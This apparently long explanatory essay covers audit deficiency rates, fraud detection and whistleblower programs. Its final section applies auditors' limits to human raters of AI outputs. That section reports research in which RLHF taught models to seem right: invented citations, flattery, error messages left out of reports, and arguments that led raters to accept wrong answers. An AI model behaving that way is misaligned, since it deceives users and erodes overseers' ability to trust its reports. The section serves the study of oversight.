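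Kramer's other clue is that the latest Big Four reports have different dates. Deloitte's and KPMG's are dated May 21, 2026, PricewaterhouseCoopers' June 12 and Ernst & Young's July 22, though the PCAOB published all four on August 13. The previous year's reports were all dated February 26, 2025. Kramer suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board, or less probably the SEC, to remove findings that the inspectors had proposed.

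Kramer acknowledges that this is speculation, since the law keeps these challenges confidential. The rules would allow it, and the PCAOB (2026) has updated one earlier inspection report because of an SEC decision. But a delay could have many causes, and no published evidence shows that anyone removed a finding from the Big Four reports.

The timing counts somewhat against his suspicion. On September 25, 2025, the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, reported that deficiency rates at the six largest firms were falling again, and told Thomson Reuters that this was certain. The new chair took office only in February 2026. But Botic did not yet know how large the fall would be, so later changes to the findings could still explain part of the fall.

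The firms credit their own efforts. Ernst & Young called its result a direct consequence of a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB's *Staff Update 2024 Inspection Activities* gave more modest reasons for the previous year's improvement, including more in-person work, better training of junior staff and closer supervision. These changes could well have kept helping in 2025, but nobody has measured how much.

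Kramer complained that the PCAOB had published no study to explain the 2025 results. A staff report in October 2026 then described continued improvement across a broad range of firms, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*. The PCAOB's own report can't settle whether the regulator became more lenient. Audit committees are better placed to find out, because accounting firms may show them the draft findings. Kramer urges the committees to ask which findings were dropped before publication.

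Future rates may be harder to compare with these. The new board plans to judge each firm's overall system of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (2026).

### Results from the UK

A different regulator, the FRC, inspects the Big Four's British firms. It inspected 116 audits in its 2025–26 cycle and judged that 79 percent needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier, according to its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*. The number that needed significant improvements fell from ten to three.

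| Accounting firms | Audits inspected | No more than limited improvements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Six largest | 103 | 83% |
| Others | 13 | 46% |

At each of the Big Four's British firms, at least 89 percent of inspected audits met this standard for the second year in a row. That makes a low deficiency rate at their American firms more believable. It doesn't confirm a sudden improvement there in 2025, because the British results hardly changed and the FRC grades audits on its own scale.

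A common objection to the American deficiency rates, raised by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), is that inspectors aim for risky audits, so the rates do not represent all audits. In Britain, the FRC this year added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms and found no significant difference in quality. The comparison included at most 103 audits, so it could have missed a moderate difference, but it does not support the idea that ordinary audits are much better than the ones inspectors choose.

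Auditors had the most trouble where they had to challenge managers' judgment. Inspectors found problems in 49 percent of the cases where they looked at impairment (whether a company should write down assets that have lost value), compared with 24 percent for revenue. The most common fault in impairment work was that auditors didn't challenge the company's assumptions enough.

### How auditors respond to fraud risks

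General deficiency rates cover every kind of missing evidence, so we can learn little from them about how auditors look for fraud. The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) examined this directly in *Insufficient audit procedures in response to fraud risks* (2025). It reviewed 32 audits by 13 firms, covering accounts for 2022 and 2023. In each audit, it checked the auditors' work on the risk of management overriding controls and on at least one fraud risk specific to the client.

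In 23 of the 32 audits (72 percent), the auditor had not gathered enough suitable evidence on one or more of these risks. The problem was more common at firms that do not audit "public interest entities", such as listed companies and banks (17 of 20 audits), than at firms that do (6 of 12).

| Problem | Audits, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Too little evidence on at least one fraud risk | 23 |
| Inadequate work on management override | 15 |
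| No adequate element of surprise | 13 |
| Inadequate tests of journal entries | 11 |
| Inaccurate account of the fraud work in the published opinion | 10 |
| Insufficient professional skepticism | 6 |

The auditors had nearly always considered fraud. Their usual mistake was to identify a risk and then run the same tests they would have run anyway. Some announced in advance which warehouses they would visit for the inventory count. Others asked managers about an entry and accepted the answer without looking at the entry's supporting documents.

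The AFM's examples of bribery risk closely resemble the earlier case of an $80,000 payment to an agent. One auditor obtained a list of agents' commissions but did not read the contracts or check what the agents had done for the money. Auditors often treated such payments as immaterial, although the sales the agents had helped to win were clearly material. Some did not properly follow up entries with suspicious descriptions, including "kick-back".

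Cases like the missed entry labeled "kick-back" are evidence that some frauds go unnoticed because auditors don't pursue what they have already found, not because of skilled forgery. This is consistent with the experiment in which some audit seniors saw a stark warning sign but asked for no further tests.

The AFM chose audits in which the auditor had identified several fraud risks, which gave it more chances to find a fault, so the 72 percent is not an estimate for all Dutch audits. The AFM also did not report whether any of the 32 companies had committed fraud.

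An earlier AFM review, *More rigorous stance needed by auditors in fraud risk analysis* (2023), examined how auditors identify fraud risks. The AFM reported shortcomings in 27 of 32 audits and said that auditors had failed to recognize obvious fraud risks in half of them. It later reviewed 12 audits at six firms that audit public interest entities and found that their analysis of fraud risks had improved. That follow-up did not repeat the 2025 review of the auditors' tests.

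### Do deficiencies predict false accounts?

The profession's main reply to high deficiency rates is that the accounts usually turn out to be right. Only one of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a restatement, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). The six firms had 39 deficient audits, so at most one of those 39 led to a restatement.

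Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, go further and argue that restatements are the better measure. An audit exists to ensure that the accounts are free of material misstatement, so in their view its quality should depend on how often audited accounts turn out to be wrong. They find that serious restatements have affected fewer than 5 percent of listed companies a year since 2007, and 5 percent is a common rule of thumb for acceptable audit risk. On this measure, audits were very good even while inspectors were faulting 46 percent of them. (A professorship in Ernst & Young's name helped to fund the research.)

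The researchers also discuss an objection based on a thought experiment. One auditor does no work and signs a clean opinion, while another does a thorough audit and signs the same opinion. If both companies' accounts happen to be right, the two audits are equally accurate. They answer that an auditor who does no work will eventually be wrong, so accuracy over many audits will reveal the difference.

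That answer depends on misstatements eventually coming to light. Williams, who chaired the PCAOB when the rate was 46 percent, disputed this assumption: "If errors are not uncovered, there is no restatement." She added that restatements tend to increase when companies change auditors, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chair Williams Criticizes Restatements as Indicator of Audit Quality*.

The Andersen experiment supports her. Restatements were about three times as common at Andersen's former clients, where new auditors were looking hard for problems, as at other companies. If only one misstatement in three is normally found, a restatement rate of 2 percent implies that 6 percent of accounts are materially wrong, above the 5 percent rule of thumb. Restatement rates may therefore be low partly because misstatements go undetected, which is the failure the rates are supposed to measure.

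Aobdia tested the connection between deficiencies and restatements with confidential PCAOB data on 3,997 audits inspected from 2003 to 2012. Inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 27 percent of them. If the company restated its accounts, the probability of a deficiency was about 11 percentage points higher. To see what this means, suppose that 100 of 1,000 inspected companies restate their accounts:

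| | Restated | Not restated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient audit | 37 | 233 | 270 |
| No deficiency found | 63 | 667 | 730 |

About 14 percent of the deficient audits are linked to a restatement, compared with 9 percent of those without a deficiency. A deficiency is therefore a weak warning sign, and most restatements concern audits in which inspectors found no deficiency.

The inspections themselves may create part of the link, if an inspector's question leads the auditor to find an error that the company then corrects. But inspectors look at only parts of each audit, which would make the link appear weaker than it is.

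Other public signs of poor audits did not predict deficiencies well either. Together, the measures Aobdia tested explained only 6 to 15 percent of the variation. Aobdia's later study, *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality*, compared 15 such measures with the results of PCAOB inspections and firms' internal inspections. Only three, including restatements, were associated with both.

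The evidence on missed fraud is less direct. Doxey and colleagues cite research in which restatements were the strongest predictor of SEC enforcement over accounting. Audit deficiencies are loosely linked to restatements, and restatements to alleged fraud, but neither link shows how often a deficient audit misses a fraud that a sound one would have caught.

### Forged evidence in a complete file

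Inspectors are good at noticing that an auditor skipped a test, but they have trouble spotting false evidence because they read the same documents the auditor accepted, usually later. At HealthSouth, the file for the questioned asset would have contained an invoice apparently supporting it. An inspector could have criticized the auditors for not going to see the asset, but would have had little reason to suspect the invoice.

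Peregrine's audit file would have contained a signed bank confirmation that matched the company's records. An inspector might have asked why the company had supplied the bank's address, and would probably have found the auditor's many other faults. But someone had to contact the real bank to learn that the balance was false.

An audit can miss a large fraud even when the audit has no deficiencies. In the earlier example, where forged invoices pass inspection 90 percent of the time, an auditor who tests 100 items misses a $3 million fraud about 74 percent of the time. When that happens, the file contains 100 completed tests with matching documents, and an inspector may reasonably conclude that the auditor did enough.

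Inspections may still help indirectly by making auditors work harder. Aobdia (2018), in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, found that after a serious finding, firms put more effort into the inspected audit and into other audits by the same office or partner. More effort should expose more errors and careless frauds. It helps against a good forgery only if the auditor uses the extra hours to seek evidence from outside the company rather than checking more of the company's own papers.

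## What raises the chance that fraud is found

An organization can find more fraud by hearing from people who already know about it, making its checks harder to prepare for, or getting evidence that the fraudster does not control. ACFE's 2026 survey compares victims with and without such safeguards.

| Safeguard | Victims that had it | Median loss with it | Without it | Median duration with it | Without it |
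|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 73% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 17 months |
| Fraud training for employees | 67% | $85,000 | $141,000 | 12 months | 15 months |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Active monitoring of data | 49% | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
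| Dedicated fraud team | 54% | $100,000 | $125,000 | 11 months | 15 months |

For each safeguard, victims that had it lost less than those that didn't, and the frauds against them ended sooner. As with external audits, the table can't show how much of the difference any one safeguard caused.

### Hotlines and training

A hotline helps most when the person an employee would normally tell is involved in the fraud. If a warehouse worker at the pump company knows that a delivery never arrived, but the worker's supervisor signed the receipt, a hotline lets the worker report it anonymously without going through the supervisor. Most hotlines are no longer mainly telephone lines. In ACFE's cases, 46 percent of whistleblowers who used a formal channel used a web form, and 23 percent used a telephone. Among victim organizations with at least 100 employees, 85 percent had a hotline, compared with 24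 percent of smaller ones.

Training is supposed to teach employees what fraud looks like and where to report it. ACFE states that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71 percent of the employees who gave such tips had received training and 29 percent had not. But most victims train their employees, so most tips would come from trained employees even if training did nothing. A fairer comparison divides each share of tips by the matching share of victims:

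- with training: 71% ÷ 67% = 1.06
- without training: 29% ÷ 33% = 0.88
- ratio: 1.06 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 1.2

Trained workforces produced about 1.2 times as many successful tips per case as untrained ones. Even that small advantage may come from something other than training, such as the hotlines that larger organizations also tend to have.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), the largest study of hotlines, analyzed nearly two million reports made through the internal systems of more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits.

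Companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits, which suggests that managers use the reports to fix problems before outsiders learn of them. If more reports simply meant more problems, these companies should have had more lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives the size of the effect in an earlier version of the study. Companies that used their internal reporting systems one standard deviation more than average had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. They did not have more reports to regulators.

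Better management could also lead to both more reports and fewer lawsuits. The companies that used their systems most were older and more profitable, and those with weaker governance used them less. The researchers controlled for related differences, but hotlines were not assigned at random.

The study is also only indirectly about fraud. Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9 percent of the reports, business integrity (including bribery and falsified records) 15.7 percent, and misuse of company assets 11.8 percent. Only 0.7 percent were about accounting, which is at most about 14,000 reports, or fewer than 14 per company over the whole period. Lawsuits may therefore have fallen more because managers resolved harassment complaints than because they stopped frauds.

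### Protection and rewards

Employees who expose fraud often lose their jobs, so the law can encourage tips by reducing that risk or by paying people to take it. A European Union directive takes the first approach by requiring organizations with at least 50 staff to set up internal reporting channels and protect the people who use them, according to U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*. The evidence that legal protection alone produces more tips is weak. At large American companies, the share of frauds that employees exposed fell after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave them new protection.

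The main American program that rewards people for reporting securities fraud dates from 2010. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a person qualifies by voluntarily giving the SEC original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties. The award is 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC collects, so even a good tip earns nothing if the SEC collects no money. If the SEC collects $20 million from the pump company, the warehouse worker could receive between $2 million and $6 million.

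A reward that grows with the penalty could tempt people to let a fraud get bigger before they report it. The SEC therefore reduces awards for unreasonable delay, which it did eight times in fiscal 2025. It also reduces awards for people who took part in the misconduct, which it did four times that year, and may pay more to people who first used their company's own reporting system.

The latest totals come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), its 2025 report, and Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). Each fiscal year ends on September 30.

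| Fiscal year | People who received awards | Total awards |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | more than $255 million |
| 2025 | 48 | more than $60 million |
| 2026 | 65 | more than $158 million |

A few large cases dominate these totals. About a third of the 2026 money went to one person, who received more than $50 million for information about a company that had misled investors about one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that SEC enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026, continuing a decline. Because awards follow successful cases, fewer cases now could mean fewer awards in later years, which could give whistleblowers less reason to come forward.

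Award totals show that some tips were useful, but not that the money prompted them. The comparison between healthcare and other industries suggested that rewards encourage employees to come forward, but it relied on very few cases. Berger and Lee tested the effect on fraud itself in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). State laws had already exposed some companies to whistleblower rewards before 2010, so the new federal program changed less for them. Relative to these companies, the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by between a tenth and a quarter at companies newly exposed to rewards. This result assumes that fraud would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups. It is still better evidence than ACFE's 7 percent difference in losses, which concerns rewards offered by employers and available at only 14 percent of victims.

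Tips also seem to help once a case is open. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Call, Martin and colleagues found that when a whistleblower was involved, regulators started proceedings sooner, penalties were higher and prison sentences were longer. However, employees may be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would draw heavier penalties even without a whistleblower.

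### What useless tips cost

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. At half an hour each, reviewing the 12,000 tips from 2025 would take 6,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs for a year, though the SEC can presumably dismiss many of them faster.

Excluding those two people, there were about 15,000 tips, or roughly 310 for each person who received an award that year. This ratio overstates how many tips are useless, because awards come years after the tips that earned them and a sound tip may lead to a penalty too small to qualify for an award. The whistleblowers labeled only 11 percent of the year's tips as concerning company disclosures and accounts.

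The SEC has more and more reports to sort, as well as claims for awards. It received a record 53,753 reports in fiscal 2025, including complaints and referrals from other sources, nearly 19 percent more than the year before, according to Troutman (2026). In the same year it turned down 275 people who claimed awards, so only about one in seven of those who got a final answer received one. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous claims, and it barred five people.

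Companies face a smaller version of this problem. Stubben and Welch mention employees who expect to be fired and file a complaint to gain legal protection as whistleblowers. A false report can also harm an innocent colleague, and counts of fines and lawsuits leave out that harm. Still, a tip usually names a person, place or transaction, so a few phone calls may show whether it is true, whereas an auditor with no lead must search the whole ledger.

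### Surprise audits

HealthSouth's accountants could hide false entries because they knew which amounts their auditors would question. Unpredictable checks remove this advantage. Suppose the pump company keeps inventory in ten warehouses and its auditor visits two a year. If the auditor announces the visits, a manager with hollow stacks in one warehouse can fill them before the auditor arrives. If the auditor does the same amount of work but picks the two warehouses at random and arrives without warning, the chance of visiting that warehouse at least once is 20 percent in one year and 59 percent over four years.

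In ACFE's survey, victims that used surprise audits had half the median loss and half the median duration of those that did not. The losses per month were almost the same:

- with surprise audits: $74,000 ÷ 8 months ≈ $9,300 a month
- without: $149,000 ÷ 16 months ≈ $9,300 a month

Dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate, but the match suggests that people stole at about the same speed in both groups and that the frauds ended earlier in one of them, as we would expect if surprise audits cut frauds short.

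The same pattern would also appear if surprise audits did nothing and well-run organizations both used them and caught fraud early by other means. Among victim organizations with at least 100 employees, 52 percent used surprise audits, compared with 16 percent of smaller ones. Size alone can't explain the gap in losses, because the median loss varies by size only from $100,000 to $126,000. But ACFE compares one safeguard at a time without adjusting for the others that larger organizations tend to have. The survey also leaves out organizations where surprise audits prevented fraud and those where they failed to expose it.

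### What the prospect of an audit prevents

A randomized trial can avoid these problems. The economist Benjamin Olken ran one on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia and published it in 2007 as *Monitoring Corruption*. Government auditors normally checked about 4 percent of such projects. Olken randomly chose some of the villages after they had won the funding but before they started building, and told them that auditors would certainly check their projects and present the findings at an open village meeting.

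Olken measured theft independently of the auditors' findings. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and other staff collected local prices and wages. Olken then compared each road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. In villages with the usual small risk of an audit, about 28 percent of the spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced this by about 8 percentage points.

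Much of that benefit came from money that officials never took. This is deterrence, and a detection share cannot measure it. Suppose that companies learn their audits will be more thorough, and the number of frauds falls from 100 to 70. Auditors are first to find 10 percent of the frauds, and other people find 30 percent:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds committed | 100 | 70 |
| Found first by auditors | 10 | 7 |
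| Found first by others | 30 | 21 |
| Auditors' detection share | 10 ÷ 40 = 25% | 7 ÷ 28 = 25% |
| Auditors' detection rate | 10% | 10% |

The audits have prevented 30 frauds, yet the auditors' detection share and detection rate have not changed. The low share of frauds that external auditors find is therefore not proof that audits are nearly worthless, nor is it evidence that they deter fraud. Researchers have to measure deterrence separately, as Olken did. In the Indian trial of pollution audits, researchers also did this by measuring the factories' emissions as well as looking at what the auditors reported.

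About a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. Even a guaranteed audit can miss theft, and some officials apparently judged that they could get past the auditors. Some project leaders also changed their methods, giving more of the jobs to their relatives.

In the same trial, Olken also tried to involve villagers by inviting more of them to meetings where officials accounted for the money and by giving out anonymous comment forms. On average, these measures had little effect on missing spending. They helped only where villagers had enough personal reason to act and local leaders could not take control of the process. A reporting channel may therefore achieve little by itself, even though tips expose more known frauds than anything else.

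Listed companies can't copy the main change in the Indonesian trial, because they already have an audit every year. Each audit has a low chance of finding fraud, but that chance could rise if auditors were more likely to examine a particular account or warehouse closely, or if a close examination were more likely to expose what is wrong. A village road is also easier to check than a company's accounts, since an engineer can dig it up.

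### Evidence from outside the company

The pump company's auditor could dig deeper by asking outsiders. In the earlier example, $3 million of a $100 million balance was false and each forged invoice passed inspection 90 percent of the time, so checking 100 invoices exposed the fraud only 26 percent of the time. Suppose that a direct question to the customer exposes a false invoice 80 percent of the time:

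chance that one question exposes the fraud = 3% × 80% = 2.4%

chance that 30 questions expose it = 1 − 0.976^30 ≈ 52%

Asking 30 customers would be twice as likely to expose the fraud as inspecting 100 invoices. Even if half of the customers never replied and the auditor had to rely on the company's papers for those customers, the chance of exposing the fraud would be about 33 percent.

The 80 percent is an assumption, and the actual chance of detection depends on who controls the exchange. If the company supplies a false address, as at Peregrine, the chance is close to zero. An auditor can avoid this by finding the bank's or customer's contact details independently, or by using an electronic system like the one that ended the Peregrine fraud. We can't tell from one case how often such systems work.

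### Fraud specialists and screening software

Forensic accountants investigate suspected fraud for a living, so they see far more of it than ordinary auditors do. They could help an audit team design tests based on how a manager would hide fraud. In practice, specialists often become involved late. In 21 percent of ACFE's cases, the victim alerted an outside investigator or forensic specialist after the fraud was discovered.

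In ACFE's survey, victims with their own fraud team lost 20 percent less than those without, which was one of the smaller differences in the survey. This is probably weak evidence about specialists on an external audit, who would have different duties and less time. The best test would assign specialists to some audits at random and count the misstatements they found, but frauds are so rare that the trial would have to be very large.

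The 49 percent of victims that actively monitored their data had losses 53 percent lower than the rest. But automated monitoring was first to expose only 3 percent of all the frauds. Even if all of those were at victims that monitored their data, that is at most about 6 percent of the frauds there. So either most of the difference in losses has other causes, or monitoring works mainly by deterring people and by giving managers better figures to review. The frauds it did expose were short, with a median duration of 7 months.

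For false accounts at listed companies, the difficulty is precision, the fraction of flagged companies that actually committed fraud. *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms Using a Machine Learning Approach* (Bao, Ke and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known screening model that learned from past SEC cases and ranked companies by their published figures. Of the 1 percent of yearly accounts it ranked most suspicious, only about one in 20 matched a fraud that the SEC later acted on.

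True precision may be higher, because a flagged fraud that nobody found counts as a false alarm. If only one fraud in three comes to light and the model flags hidden frauds as readily as known ones, about three in 20 flagged accounts were fraudulent. At $20,000 per investigation, as in the earlier example, each fraud found would then cost about $130,000, compared with $400,000 if the true figure is one in 20.

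Newer AI systems can also read contracts, emails and minutes, which might reveal side agreements that aren't in the ledgers. Auditors need to know how many honest companies such a system flags for each fraud it finds, but published figures on this from real audits are scarce. A test on known frauds alone can't provide this number, because a system that flags every company would find all of them.

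### The revised international standard

All 16 members of the IAASB approved its revised fraud standard, ISA 240 (Revised), in March 2025. Some respondents to the draft had asked the board to state that auditors are not responsible for detecting fraud. IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) explains that the board refused because auditors must obtain reasonable assurance that accounts contain no material fraud, and to do that they have to look for it.

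The sharpest disagreement was about dropping the sentence that let auditors accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Accounting firms feared that this would make auditors responsible for authenticating everything. Regulators wanted the IAASB to also remove the principle from ISA 200, the general standard, but it left that to a later project.

Auditors still don't have to design tests to find forgeries. They must investigate documents that seem false, but a good forgery gives them no reason for suspicion.

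The board dropped the reference to past experience of managers' honesty because it wanted auditors to approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes". Some respondents objected that the old wording had reminded auditors to set aside beliefs based on that experience. Others wanted the board to require a "suspicious mindset", but it declined because it did not want to blur the line between an audit and a forensic investigation.

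Several other changes bear on the remedies above:

- If a company has a whistleblower program, the auditor must understand how it works. This gives auditors a route to the tips that seldom reach them now.
- Auditors must include something unpredictable in their response to fraud risks, both in the audit as a whole and in the tests of particular accounts. How much is a matter of judgment.
- Auditors must not design tests in a way that favors evidence supporting managers' claims.
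- Near the end, the auditor has to step back and consider the evidence on fraud as a whole.
- Auditors must investigate every suspected fraud far enough to understand it, and may then drop only those that are clearly inconsequential. The board added this exception because a large company may receive many baseless allegations.

If fraud was among the most significant matters in the audit, the auditor must also describe it in the published opinion, under a heading that mentions fraud. The board dropped a plan to require other auditors to state that they had no such matter to report, because readers might take this as assurance that there was no fraud. It was also wary of stock phrases, which had appeared in some opinions in the Netherlands after a similar rule took effect there.

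Revising the standard does not guarantee that auditors will act differently. The old standard already required an element of surprise, yet Dutch inspectors found no adequate one in 13 of the 32 audits they reviewed. The revision gives regulators clearer grounds for criticizing such audits, which may matter more than the wording itself.

The international revision does not change audits of listed American companies, which still follow the PCAOB's own fraud standard. Audits of other American organizations follow the AICPA's August 2026 standard.

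The international standard takes effect in December 2026, so there are no results yet. For a company whose financial year ends on December 31, the first audit under the standard will cover 2027 and end in early 2028. Inspectors could then check fairly quickly whether auditors had changed their tests. Learning whether auditors find more fraud will take longer, because financial statement frauds in ACFE's survey ran for a median of 24 months before anyone discovered them.

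## What auditors' limits imply for people who rate AI outputs

Raters, like auditors, judge work that someone else prepared, usually in limited time. A company can learn from one audit what the next will probably cover. An AI model adapts to its raters far more directly, because developers use the ratings to change it.

### How ratings change a model

The common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

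1. Raters score a model's answers or pick the better of two.
2. Developers use these ratings to train a second program, the reward model, which predicts how a rater would score any answer. Asking a person every time would cost too much.
3. The original model writes many more answers, and the training process makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Suppose a customer asks an AI model how long a pump's warranty lasts, and the manual doesn't give a warranty period. The model should say that, but it might instead answer "five years" and cite section 4.2. A rater with only a few minutes may prefer the wrong answer because it looks more helpful and better supported. If this happens often, training makes invented references more common, even if nobody wants that and the model has no intention to deceive.

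A model trained this way is optimized for approval. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* describes the process as a kind of selection. Raters penalize the misrepresentations they catch and reward the ones they miss, so accidental errors can gradually turn into more sophisticated deception.

Scott Emmons, an AI researcher, gives a more formal account in AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024). In his theory, training maximizes how well the human believes the model did, based on what the human can observe. A model can score higher by doing better work or by making its work look better than it is. If a program fails, for example, the model may improve its score by leaving the error messages out of its report.

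Raters do reward some of the wrong things. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of rating data from the AI developer Anthropic, in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent. On one of the tests, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and statements that are true but leave a false impression.

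### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training makes errors harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

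The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on tests they wrote. Raters didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgments.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on general preferences from a website where users compare AI answers, and another on ratings of arguments about these passages. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the student raters, who wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, mostly simple ones.

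| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of answers that were actually correct barely rose. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote more varied tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain it either.

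On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the invented evidence was more convincing and the model's arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so students relied more on tests they wrote themselves, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One passed every test the student wrote but only 27 percent of the official tests, compared with 58 percent for the untrained model's program for the same problem. HealthSouth's accountants studied what their auditors checked and hid false entries elsewhere. Training produced a similar result here, though no one planned it.

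When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of high imitated ratings, the remaining wrong answers misled raters far less often. The problem therefore came from the training signal, not from reinforcement learning in general.

But the study's reading task has a serious weakness. In an ICLR blog post, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They found that the reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained was given so little of each passage that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were impossible to answer from it. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

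The critics then repeated the training with general preferences, using full passages and a newer model that reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they went back to the shortened passages, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the model's predicted rating rose. So the missing text mattered, though it may not explain the whole original result.

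Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of a realistic rating setup. Real raters often judge answers without reading every source, but developers would normally let the model read the text it is asked about. The reading results are therefore closer to a worst case than to ordinary training. The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, so it is unknown how often raters would accept the 28 percent of answers that were still wrong. They also did not retest the programming task. They agree that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

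### Why a known miss rate may not hold

Suppose a developer tests its raters and finds that they miss 10 percent of flawed answers. If 200 of 1,000 answers are flawed, the raters accept 20 of the flawed ones. If they also accept all 800 correct answers, only about 2 percent of the 820 accepted answers are flawed.

But the 10 percent miss rate is an average over flaws of different difficulty. If about 22 of the 200 flaws were hard, raters who caught every easy flaw and missed 90 percent of the hard ones would miss 10 percent overall. Training penalizes the easy flaws until they disappear, and the result of training depends on what replaces them.

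| Out of 1,000 answers | Before training | Easy flaws become correct answers | Easy flaws become hard flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 978 | 800 |
| Flawed answers | 200 | 22 | 200 |
| Flawed answers that raters accept | 20 | 20 | 180 |
| Approval rate | 82% | 99.8% | 98% |
| Flawed share of accepted answers | 2% | 2% | 18% |

In the last column, the raters are as careful as before, but 18 percent of the answers they accept are flawed. The developer could easily overlook this, because approval is close to 100 percent whether training has fixed the flaws or hidden them. Even measuring the miss rate again would give 90 percent in both cases, since only hard flaws remain. The developer also has to find out how many answers are flawed.

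The outcome depends on whether the model can more easily learn to be right or to seem right. In the critics' repeat of the reading task, the model had the whole passage, and training made it more accurate. In the original version, it rarely had enough information to be right, so sounding right was the main way to score well. Real training probably teaches some of both. I expect the worse outcome mainly on questions that are too hard for the model.

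The measured shifts are also much smaller than a shift from 10 to 90 percent. If 20 percent of programs were flawed, then with the miss rates for programming, the flawed share of accepted programs would rise from about 7 percent to about 11 percent.

Developers can check their raters by planting known flaws, but those may differ from the flaws that training produces. Earlier researchers built a detector that uses a model's internal activity to spot flawed programs, and it was almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues found that a similar detector did little better than guessing on their own model's programs. A better test is to have experts check, without a time limit, a random sample of answers that raters accepted.

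### Raters with AI assistants

If raters miss flaws because they lack time or knowledge, an AI assistant might help. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Unaided groups of three raters were right 62.5 percent of the time, and an AI model alone was right 65.3 percent of the time. The groups and the model often erred on different items, so choosing the correct answer whenever either gave it would have raised accuracy to 78 percent.

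The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, an AI model suggested up to three answers with reasons. In the other, it split the question into parts and filled in the parts where its confidence was high.

| Raters' accuracy on items the AI model got wrong | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Question split into parts | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On items the model got right, the two kinds of help raised the raters' accuracy by 7 and 12 percentage points. Their overall accuracy therefore hardly changed, even though they corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. They also recognized only 81 and 85 percent of the detailed unsafe plans with help, compared with 90 percent without it. The study did not randomize the comparison, so differences other than the help may have contributed.

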